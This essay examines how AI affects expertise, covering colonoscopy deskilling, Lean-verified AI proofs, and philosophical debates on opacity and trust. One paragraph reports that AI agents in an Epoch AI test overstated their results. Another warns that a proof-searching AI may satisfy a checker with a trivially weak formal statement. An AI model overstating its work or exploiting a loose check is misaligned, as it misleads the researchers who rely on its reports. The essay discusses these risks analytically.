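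Even if AI caused the whole drop, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have become less attentive because they were used to the system pointing things out. If so, they might recover quickly once they knew the AI was off for good. The missed adenomas would be just as serious for patients, but retraining the doctors would be the wrong remedy.

However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the finding of another study, by Okumura and colleagues, "a reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. Experience with such a system may therefore teach endoscopists what to look for, as it did with Go players. The Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it is too early to assume that AI generally makes endoscopists worse.

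### Losing skill and losing the ability to check

An endoscopist can easily check a spot that the AI marks, by looking at it closely or removing it for a pathologist to examine. Checking that the AI has missed nothing requires searching the bowel independently, which is the skill that may have declined in Poland.

Suppose an AI finds 80% of adenomas, an endoscopist finds 70%, and their errors are independent. Together they find 94%. If the endoscopist's own rate falls to 55%, the pair still finds 91%, so the decline is hard to notice while the AI is working, even though the pair now misses 9 adenomas in 100 instead of 6. If the AI fails on an unusual kind of growth, the endoscopist misses 45 in 100 instead of 30.

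Deskilling can also make an AI look more useful than it is. If a hospital compares its endoscopists with and without AI after they have lost some skill, their lower scores without it make the AI appear to help more, although no more patients benefit. A fair comparison needs a record of how the experts performed before they had the AI.

Losing a skill matters less when people can check the AI's results without it. An engineer who forgets how to draw a filter by hand can still measure whether a chip works, and a computer can verify a formal proof for someone who could never have found it. In colonoscopy, experts check the AI largely through their own search, so losing that skill would be serious.

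Go professionals had strong reasons to keep their unaided skill, because they earn their living playing without AI. After a game, they can check every move with a program to find their mistakes. An endoscopist gets the AI's help during the task and may never learn about a missed adenoma. The grandmasters' study sessions were closer to the Go players' practice than to the endoscopists' work, because they tried each puzzle before seeing the answer and then faced new ones alone. These differences might explain why AI seems to have helped the Go players and possibly harmed the endoscopists, but games and colonoscopies differ in too many ways to be sure.

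Hospitals could monitor for deskilling by regularly turning the AI off, but this would require many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one, they would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before and 800 after, and some patients would lose whatever benefit the AI provides. Testing endoscopists on recorded videos with known adenomas would be faster and put no patient at risk. It would test whether they can still recognize an adenoma on screen, but not whether they still move the camera carefully enough to find one.

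## Mathematical proofs written by AI

Endoscopists check an AI's work largely by repeating its search, but mathematicians can check its proofs automatically with software such as Lean. No other field has such a reliable check. Experts may still contribute in mathematics, but probably not by catching faulty steps.

### The four-color dispute

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer's help. They supposed that some maps need five colors and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer showed that the map could be shrunk there and that a four-coloring of the smaller map would lead to a four-coloring of the original. The smaller map needs only four colors, so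 the original does too, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and nobody could realistically repeat its work by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko accepted the four-color theorem but argued, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), that accepting it changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Mathematicians can survey an ordinary proof, meaning they can read all of it and see that it works, but nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. Those who believed it were relying on evidence that the program and the machine worked, much as physicists rely on their instruments. Tymoczko imagined Martians with a mathematical genius called Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and later starts announcing results without proofs, until the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof.

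Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 paper on the four-color theorem imagined Simon, a Martian mathematician whose results people accept on his word. There is more reason to trust a computer than Simon, because people can inspect a program and run a different one on the same problem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-color theorem that the proof checker Coq could verify in full, including the cases that earlier proofs had left to special-purpose programs. Mathematicians then had to trust only a general-purpose checker that others had used on many unrelated theorems. This makes an error much less likely, although people still cannot check the whole proof by hand.

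Appel and Haken had at least supplied the ideas and left only the cases to the machine. AI now supplies the ideas as well.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the steps or how persuasive they look.

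Lean's kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2. A formal version could say that for every number N, there is such a p larger than N. If someone forgets "larger than N", p = 3 works for every N because 3 and 5 are both prime, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

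When a conjecture is formalized incorrectly, a false statement is less dangerous than one that is true but too weak. If someone writes the twin prime conjecture as "*every* prime p has another prime at p + 2", no proof will pass the proof checker, because 7 is prime and 9 is not. But if the statement only requires one such pair, the checker will accept 3 and 5 as proof. A wide search makes this worse, because an AI looking for anything the checker accepts will find 3 and 5 long before it finds a real proof of the conjecture.

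Definitions can cause the same trouble. In Lean, 2 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and 1/0 also equals 0. A formula can look right to a mathematician who doesn't know these conventions but mean something else. Someone has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, and preferably try the definitions on examples with known answers. This usually takes far less reading than the proof would, but it requires knowing both the mathematics and Lean.

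*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven experts on Lean, discusses OpenAI's large release of October 2026. It calls the mathematics astonishing and important, but reports that many of the formal proofs diverge from the accompanying papers "in subtle or significant ways" and that OpenAI has retracted some results. A reader who saw that Lean had accepted a proof, and then read only the paper, could easily believe something Lean never checked.

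### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979, and OpenAI released another proof a few hours later. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers, or matrix, into a single number. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the permanent adds all the products that take one entry from each row and each column, and the determinant subtracts half of these products instead of adding them.

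For a 20-by-20 matrix, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that computes it in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

VP contains the polynomials that a circuit of additions and multiplications can compute in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. VNP contains sums of exponentially many terms that are each easy to compute, and the permanent is one of the hardest of these. Over ordinary numbers, proving VP ≠ VNP therefore amounts to proving that the permanent has no efficient circuit. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives Anthropic's result. For some constant c above zero, the number of steps must be at least

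2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3)).

The exponent on the right grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, and the theorem rules out an efficient method. But the exponent grows very slowly. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix would need at least 2.9 million steps, while the best known method needs around 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. The number of steps actually required could lie anywhere between the two.

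Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. In finding and checking this proof, Claude came about as close to substituting for human expertise as AI has in any case. Specialists had worked on the problem for decades, but there is no sign that they supplied a missing step.

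Lean had verified both proofs before any mathematician had read all of Anthropic's. Nobody had finished reading it by November 26, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), considers the formal check much stricter than what journals normally require. He is right about the steps, since Lean checks every one, including those in tedious lemmas that a human referee may skim. Having two proofs also helps with the formal statement, because a loophole in one company's statement would probably not appear in the other's if they were written independently.

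Readers still have to interpret the theorem carefully. Anthropic's paper is titled *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, but Aaronson points out that the bound for the permanent excludes fields of characteristic 2. In those number systems, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Both descriptions can be true, because a different polynomial can separate the two classes there. A reader who took "VP ≠ VNP" to mean that the permanent is always hard would be wrong, and Lean could not detect that mistake.

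Experts learned the answer immediately but understood only some of the reasons for it. The day after the release, Aaronson said that both proofs seemed to compress a circuit in some highly nontrivial way and finish with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list. Diagonalization should let the proofs avoid one well-known obstacle, a theorem from the 1990s that explains why many other approaches to such problems fail. Aaronson suspected that there was also an explanation for how they avoid a second obstacle, but he did not yet know it. The proofs used none of the methods of Geometric Complexity Theory, a long-running research program designed to answer a question they settled.

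Many researchers had seen VP versus VNP as preparation for P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose from 95% to 96%. Tom Gur of Cambridge, whom 张 quotes from *New Scientist*, thought the proofs went far beyond previous techniques but that more study was needed to see how widely they apply. Varun Kanade of Oxford, also quoted there, expected P versus NP to require new methods. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* still described the connection as an open question on December 3. People or AI systems will have to work out why the new technique succeeds here to find out whether it extends to P versus NP, and checking the proof in Lean does not explain why it works.

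### Errors in a human proof

Proof checkers can also check proofs that people wrote. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all other finite groups. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list was complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

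In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean-verified version of the proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of code. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than 16 months, so Tymoczko's complaint applies too. It applied almost as well to the original proof, which hardly anyone can have read in full.

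Most of the problems the agents found were small, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. But 34 were more noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial was in the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. The theorem is true, but the proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the theorem in a different way.

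Decades of expert review had not produced a correct published proof of that theorem, but the experts were still right about the classification. They had probably noticed that its parts were consistent with each other and with known examples, which is good evidence for a theorem even when one argument for it fails. The result therefore reflects worse on how people checked the proof than on how well they understood the mathematics.

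The formal statement also needs more scrutiny here than in the twin prime example, because it has to define all 18 families and all 26 exceptions, including the Monster, which has about 8 × 10^53 elements. If a definition left out a real simple group, the classification would be false and Lean would reject any proof of it. But if a family's definition were loose enough to include groups that aren't simple or don't exist in the intended form, the list would be too long, and a proof that it covers every finite simple group could still pass. Group theorists therefore have good reason to read the definitions, even though they will never read the 43.1 million lines.

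### The Fields medalists' objection

In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

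A solution used to be a good sign of understanding because someone had to understand the problem to solve it. Other mathematicians would then discuss the proof, simplify it and eventually put it in a textbook. An AI can produce a solution without anyone having understood the problem. The medalists also worry that rushed releases leave out earlier work that deserves credit, and that students will lose problems they could have learned from.

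*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* gives several examples that support them. OpenAI solved one of the most famous problems about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Lean left little doubt that the solution was correct, but Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They also expect little lasting use for the 13 million lines in which Claude verified Fermat's Last Theorem, since nobody seriously doubted that theorem. Another company's AI had formalized a result about packing spheres, and the mathematicians already working on it found it easier to discard the code than to clean it up. (They did use AI for their own version.)

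In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agrees that people learn from working on problems, even unsuccessfully. At about 11, while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took the differences between neighbors, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when he later studied them.

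Gowers disagrees with the declaration about what mathematics is for. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it. Gowers doesn't want to tell the first group that their attitude is wrong. This is a fair reply to the declaration's wording, but it does less to answer the worry behind it, because an AI that solves the problems leaves the first group with less to do.

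Gowers's group at Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove theorems without insights from that research. This removed one of the group's main motivations, but Gowers still thinks it is worth studying how people prove theorems.

A single true-or-false answer can also teach experts something. Computer scientists had long wanted to know the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power of n that describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows. OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. Those colleagues now know that their intuition was wrong, even before understanding the proof, but they will need the proof to find out where their intuition failed.

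### Whether mathematicians are digesting AI's ideas

In one of the *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the medalists that standards of understanding have always changed. Nguyen cites computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which no individual can fully absorb, and says it may take a "village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces. The classification is an imperfect precedent, because each part had an author who could explain it at the time. Nguyen's prediction is more persuasive, because some groups of mathematicians already interpret AI output together.

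David Turturean used a company's research system and an unreleased Anthropic model to find a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions, an ordinary computer can efficiently imitate a quantum computer on most inputs, if efficiency is measured only by how often each looks at its input. Four theorists then studied the proof and wrote *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They divided the argument into four main steps and connected each with existing work. They also accepted weaker numerical bounds than the original to make the main ideas easier to see, which a search for the strongest theorem would have no reason to do.

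Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song also used AI to develop an algorithm, theirs for connecting all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Their algorithm is the first to run in time proportional to the size of the network without using randomness.

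Avigad and colleagues also cite two results that other mathematicians have built on, one by OpenAI about distances between points and one by Anthropic about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. People can hardly extend an idea they have not understood at all, so this reuse is better evidence of understanding than praise is.

These are favorable cases, since experts chose to work on them and may have chosen the clearest or most important proofs. The same seven experts found most of the papers in OpenAI's October release impenetrable. AI can produce proofs faster than small groups of specialists can understand them, and accurate results can pile up as curl's accurate bug reports did. AI can also help people understand proofs, as Anthropic's public models did for Blanc and colleagues. But people still have to spend time on an explanation to learn from it, as the chess grandmasters did with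 AlphaZero's puzzles.

### Research without a proof checker

In most research, experts have to check the work themselves, and their own answers may be wrong, as the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem was. This matters for tests such as *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which assesses how well AI agents solve theoretical physics problems by themselves. If people mark an AI's answers against a flawed human solution, they may mark a correct answer wrong.

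Suppose an AI solves 98% of such problems correctly, the experts' official solutions are right for 94%, and the errors are independent. If the two never give the same wrong answer, they will disagree on about 80 problems in 1,000. The AI will be right in about 59 of those and the official solution in about 19. An expert who marked the AI's work against the official solutions would therefore reject a correct answer in about three out of four disagreements.

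The expert is still useful. Comparing two independent solutions to each problem reduces 1,000 problems to 80 that need attention, and the expert can then look for the step where the two derivations first differ. But the expert has to treat the official solution as another candidate rather than as the standard. Rechecking only the disagreements will also miss any mistake that the AI and the expert share, for instance because both used the same wrong formula from the literature.

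An AI's own account of its results can also be unreliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a method for training AI models. Their method had to match a human one they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Even after experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, but the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

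An exaggerated introduction doesn't affect the correctness of a theorem verified in Lean. But readers of experimental work may have little except the write-up, which can mislead even if every number in it is accurate. Suppose a human method raises a score from 50 to 60, and a real improvement would add 15% of that gain, or 1.5 points. If an agent tries 20 useless variations and random noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best variation will appear to add about 1.9 points on average. A report on that variation alone would make it look better than the real improvement.

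Epoch AI could recognize the overstatement partly because it had a human method to compare against. Researchers working on a new question don't have one, so they need the agent's complete record, including failed attempts. They should also rerun the winning method on tests the agent has not used. That takes computing time, and the expert has to know which comparison would be fair. For a physics calculation, a second derivation may be enough.

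## Can experts know a result whose search they could not follow?

People can check a result by deriving it again, without retracing the search that found it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough to know the result, or whether someone must also be able to follow how the machine reached it. The debate began over computer simulations, long before language models could write proofs.

### Computers as instruments

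Paul Humphreys argues in a 2004 book that computation extends human abilities. Just as a telescope lets astronomers detect what they cannot see, a computer lets physicists work out equations they could not solve by hand. Thagard thinks the comparison also fits psychology and neuroscience, where models have too many interacting parts for anyone to deduce what they will do.

However, people can't inspect most of a computer's steps. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *essentially* opaque to people if their nature prevents them from knowing all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Someone who doesn't understand a thermometer can learn how it works, so its opacity is not essential. A search for a radio chip's layout can score 4 million patterns, and a person who examined one per minute without sleeping would need more than seven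 years. Humphreys cares about such practical limits and gives little weight to what people could do "in principle".

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No person or group can examine and justify every step of most scientific computations.
2. Machines nevertheless outperform people in many fields, which makes them "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities".
3. Traditional theories of knowledge deal only with what people can know and justify.
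4. Science therefore needs a theory of knowledge that does not put people at the center.

Humphreys distinguishes a hybrid scenario, in which machines do at least part of the science but people still have to understand and evaluate it, from an automated scenario, in which machines do everything and human limits no longer matter. In the hybrid scenario, models have to suit both people and machines. He found the automated scenario more interesting but wrote about the hybrid one, which he expected to last for the near term. Most AI-assisted search is still hybrid. The proof of VP ≠ VNP came close to the automated scenario for a few days, because Lean had verified it but no mathematician had read all of it.

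In the hybrid scenario, access to every step would not be enough. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognize turbulence or temperature. The 43.1 million lines of Lean that verify the classification of finite simple groups present the same problem, although anyone can read any line.

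Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys doesn't make clear which elements of a process are relevant. There may be few enough for a person to know if each is a large step, such as solving the equations for one moment in time, but if they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

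This definition fits the radio chips better, because engineers know every rule of the search but not why the resulting pattern works. Humphreys's first premise therefore limits what people can know about why a search gave its answer, but they may still be able to know that the answer is correct, as engineers do when they measure a chip.

### Whether scientists are still in control

Julian Newman replies to Humphreys that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering. He argues that if programmers divide a program into well-defined modules, people can find and correct its errors without following every operation. Durán and Formanek (2018), who discuss this argument in *Grounds for trust*, answer that good engineering creates opacity too, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one level from people working on another.

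Newman's argument applies to a program such as curl, whose maintainers can usually trace a fault once someone has shown them it exists, but not to a neural network. Engineers choose the network's layers, but training sets the weights within them, and nobody decides what each neuron does. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues more generally that some opacity in machine learning does not come from lack of skill, poor practice or human limitations, so better engineering would not remove it.

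In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) accepts that neural networks are opaque but denies that they push scientists out of science. Scientists have "epistemic control" over a tool to the extent that it meets two conditions. The tracking condition is that the tool's behavior conforms to the field's standards and that scientists can establish this. The tracing condition is that at least one scientist can explain, by those standards, how the tool reached its result. The usual method of copying DNA in a laboratory meets both conditions because biologists have a benchmark for each step and know its purpose.

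Ratti's first objection to Humphreys is that opacity interferes with only some goals. In cancer genomics, biologists cannot translate a large model into a mechanism that explains how a tumor develops. But if they only want to sort tumors into molecular types, they can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, so the tracking condition holds.

The second objection is that people choose the data, the task and the measure of success. One common measure of a model that looks for tumors combines precision P (few false alarms) and recall R (few missed tumors), as NOHARM's score does, but not always with equal weight:

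F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

where people choose β. Suppose one model has a precision of 90% and a recall of 60%, and another has the reverse. With β = 1, both score 72%. With β = 2, which gives more weight to finding tumors, the first scores 64% and the second 82%. Whoever sets β therefore decides which model wins, even if nobody understands either of them.

This is real control, but the people who have it are often not the people who use the tool. A physician reading PULSE's suggestions had no say in its training and can't trace how it ranked one patient's possible diseases. Ratti also concedes that control is only partial, because tools influence what scientists aim for. Biologists who adopt opaque models are likely to classify tumors more and explain them less. The Fields medalists similarly fear that solutions will crowd out understanding in mathematics.

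### Suggestions and findings

Scientists may not need to follow an AI's search if they only use it to get ideas. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they support it with evidence. Duede argues that how people came up with a hypothesis has no bearing on how well the evidence supports it, so scientists can let an opaque network suggest hypotheses without weakening the justification, as long as they justify those hypotheses by other means.

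In the first of Duede's two cases, mathematicians suspected that the geometry of a knot was related to its signature, a number that captures part of how it is tangled. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably a relationship to find. Three of the measurements contributed most to its accuracy. The mathematicians used these to define a new quantity, the slope, and guessed a formula. They then constructed knots that violated the formula, and corrected it to

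|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³.

The theorem covers hyperbolic knots, a large class. For these knots, twice the signature differs from the slope by at most a constant times the volume of the space around the knot, divided by the cube of a measure of how narrow that space gets. The proof does not depend on the network.

The second case is about predicting where aftershocks occur. Scientists divided the Earth into small blocks and trained a network to predict which ones would have an aftershock within a year of an earthquake. Given one block that had an aftershock and one that did not, the network rated the right one higher 85% of the time. The best existing theory scored 58%, and guessing would score 50%. The scientists then looked for known physical quantities that matched the network's predictions. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, including the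 maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all of the variation in those predictions.

The knot case is more convincing than the earthquake case because a proof establishes the result. A quantity that explains a network's predictions may not explain earthquakes, since the network could have learned a quirk of its data. Geophysicists would have to test the new theory on earthquakes that weren't used to find it.

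Duede's first premise also requires a nearly decisive test. If the test is weaker and few of the candidates are true, most positive results can be false, so people have to know how well the AI ranks candidates. They don't need to know this when Lean has verified a proof.

Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when people treat an AI's output as a finding, such as a predicted protein structure, or base an important decision on it. In medicine, the same kind of output can be a suggestion or a basis for action. Scurvy was only a suggestion until a vitamin C test confirmed it. But a physician who suspects bacterial meningitis may have to start antibiotics before the lab results arrive. If an AI's ranking prompted the treatment, the ranking is part of the justification for that treatment.

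A less obvious problem is that expensive checks leave some candidates untested. Suppose an AI ranks 200 candidate drugs and a company can afford to test five. The tests provide independent evidence about those five, but the company rejects the other 195 solely because the AI ranked them lower. Endoscopists have the same problem with growths that an AI fails to mark. Duede's defense covers only the candidates that an AI suggests.

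### Trusting a process on its record

People who can't check each answer may still have good reason to trust the process that produces them. Durán and Formanek adapt reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, whose next cup will probably be good as well. Applied to computers, the argument is:

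1. People are justified in believing a result that comes from a reliable computation.
2. They can establish that a computation is reliable without following its steps.
3. They can therefore be justified in believing the results of an opaque computation.

Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence for reliability. The first is verification and validation, which means confirming that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second is agreement between models that work in different ways, such as two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. The third is a history of successes and failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. Each source of evidence has to be reliable too, and they admit they can't say where this chain ends.

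The radio chips meet this standard well, because the ones that engineers manufactured and measured performed much as predicted. Diagnostic AI meets it less well. PULSE merges eight lists from the same model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between different models would be. A good record is also evidence only about similar cases. If an AI has been right 300 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below 1%. MAI-DxO's record, however, includes no healthy people, so it doesn't show how often the system would misdiagnose them.

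Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record alone cannot justify relying on deep learning. The field's overall record doesn't help, partly because nobody knows how many failed models researchers never reported. A particular model's test score is more relevant, but training often yields many models that do equally well on the test and then behave differently in use. Extreme cases can also be too varied for any test to cover. Because the models are opaque, scientists can rarely tell in advance when one will fail.

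Scientists have other grounds for relying on instruments and on each other. A mercury thermometer works through a known physical process, and a simulation follows a procedure that theory supports. People can usually accept an expert's answer because they are entitled to presume that experts are honest and follow good practice. Duede thinks scientists can also be justified in relying on deep learning, but that they need a new kind of justification, because neither the kind used for instruments nor the kind used for experts fits how these models work.

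For the radio chips, the familiar kind may be enough, because the surrogate model imitates a simulation based on known physics. A language model that ranks diseases doesn't imitate such a simulation, so Duede's argument is stronger there. Comparing the model to a human expert doesn't solve this problem, because physicians can hold a colleague responsible for a careless answer even though they can't inspect the colleague's intuition.

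### Someone who can answer for the result

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, makes responsibility the central issue:

1. Scientists depend on work they cannot check themselves, so they have to trust the people who did it.
2. Only someone who can take responsibility is a proper object of trust. People can rely on a rope, but a rope that breaks has not betrayed them.
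3. Scientists may therefore use an instrument they don't understand, provided that someone else understands it and can answer for it.
4. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI, and the AI cannot take responsibility for itself.
5. The accepted account of trust in science therefore does not cover research that depends on such an AI.

Koskinen does not conclude that the research is worthless. She thinks Durán and Formanek describe scientists' practice well but treat trust as if it were only reliance. One of her examples is a colorful printed patch that makes image classifiers identify almost any scene containing it as a toaster. The researchers who designed the patch could not fully explain why it worked, so nobody could have vouched for the classifiers beforehand.

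Another way to assign responsibility is to treat the person and the tool as a single extended agent. If this worked, AI would extend an expert in about the strongest sense possible. But Koskinen points out that Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the person to be able to monitor the tool, which nobody can fully do with an opaque AI. Andy Clark drops that requirement, but then the person has to answer for work that nobody can vouch for.

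The curl case supports Koskinen's emphasis on responsibility. Neither the bounty hunters who sent false reports nor Aisle's engineers could have followed every step of the AI's search. But the engineers stood behind their findings and helped to fix the faults, while the bounty hunters could open a new account the next day.

But the same case counts against the third premise, because Aisle's engineers could answer for a finding without fully understanding the AI that produced it. Anesthetists, too, take responsibility for drugs whose effect on consciousness nobody completely understands. They can answer for the choice of drug, the dose and the monitoring because other people have tested the drugs thoroughly. Someone can similarly answer for how a hospital tested an AI and how the hospital responds when the AI is wrong. Even in mathematics, where Lean can verify the steps, a person or company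 has to answer for the claim, as OpenAI did when it retracted some of its results.

### Whether experts become more valuable or only add error

Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, argues that AI will make experts more valuable. AI systems give answers without steps that people can follow. Some of the answers are wrong, and at the frontier of research only a very skilled person can tell which. As AI solves the easier problems, the remaining answers become harder and more expensive to check. Machines could help with the checking, but they would be opaque too, and people would have to maintain and repair them. Schliesser compares this to governments that appoint officials to keep track of a population and then need a way to keep track of the officials.

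The opposing view is that experts add only error once the AI is better than they are. Humphreys accepted one of its premises, that machines can be superior authorities, but did not draw this conclusion. The view also assumes that when an expert and an AI disagree, the expert cannot tell well enough which of them is right, so an expert who can change the AI's answers will make them worse on average. The article in Medical Economics came close to this view of physicians.

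The two views make different predictions about what will happen as AI improves.

| What to measure | If experts become more valuable | If experts add only error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of experts' corrections on accuracy | stays positive | turns negative |
| Need for expert checking | grows | disappears |
| Cost of checking a new answer | rises | no longer matters |
| Accuracy without expert review | falls | stays the same or rises |

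Part of Schliesser's prediction already doesn't hold in mathematics. Lean can check the steps of a very difficult proof without an expert, although experts still have to interpret the theorem. The prediction fits the curl project better, since its maintainers had more checking to do after the reports became more accurate.

The view that experts add only error also depends on the expert's objection replacing the AI's answer. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and an expert doubts 25 of its 50 wrong answers and 38 of its right ones. If the expert overrules the AI each time, and gives the right answer whenever the AI was wrong, accuracy still falls from 95% to 93.7%. But if a decisive test settles each doubt instead, the 63 tests catch 25 errors and accuracy rises to 97.5%. Testing 63 cases at random would catch only about three errors.

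An expert who is worse than the AI can therefore still be useful, as long as there is a good test that isn't too expensive or dangerous. The AI might learn to choose which cases to test, which would make the expert unnecessary again. To do that, it would need to predict accurately when it is likely to be wrong, and the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Schliesser quotes, complains that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately.

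Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, argue that how far machine learning displaces scientists depends on the task. They think scientists can hand over much of their work to it, but not the creation, testing and interpretation of its outputs. Their claim is more plausible for interpretation than for testing, since the diagnostic system MAI-DxO already chooses tests and uses the results to correct itself.

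Schliesser's claim is also hard to refute if "genuine" expertise just means whatever AI has not replaced. A fair test would be to name the experts in advance and then see whether results get worse without them. Their pay would be a poor substitute, since it could rise simply because there are fewer experts. Schliesser expects AI to threaten a lot of white-collar work and notes that junior programmers are already affected. If beginners can't get the practice they need, fewer of them may become experts.
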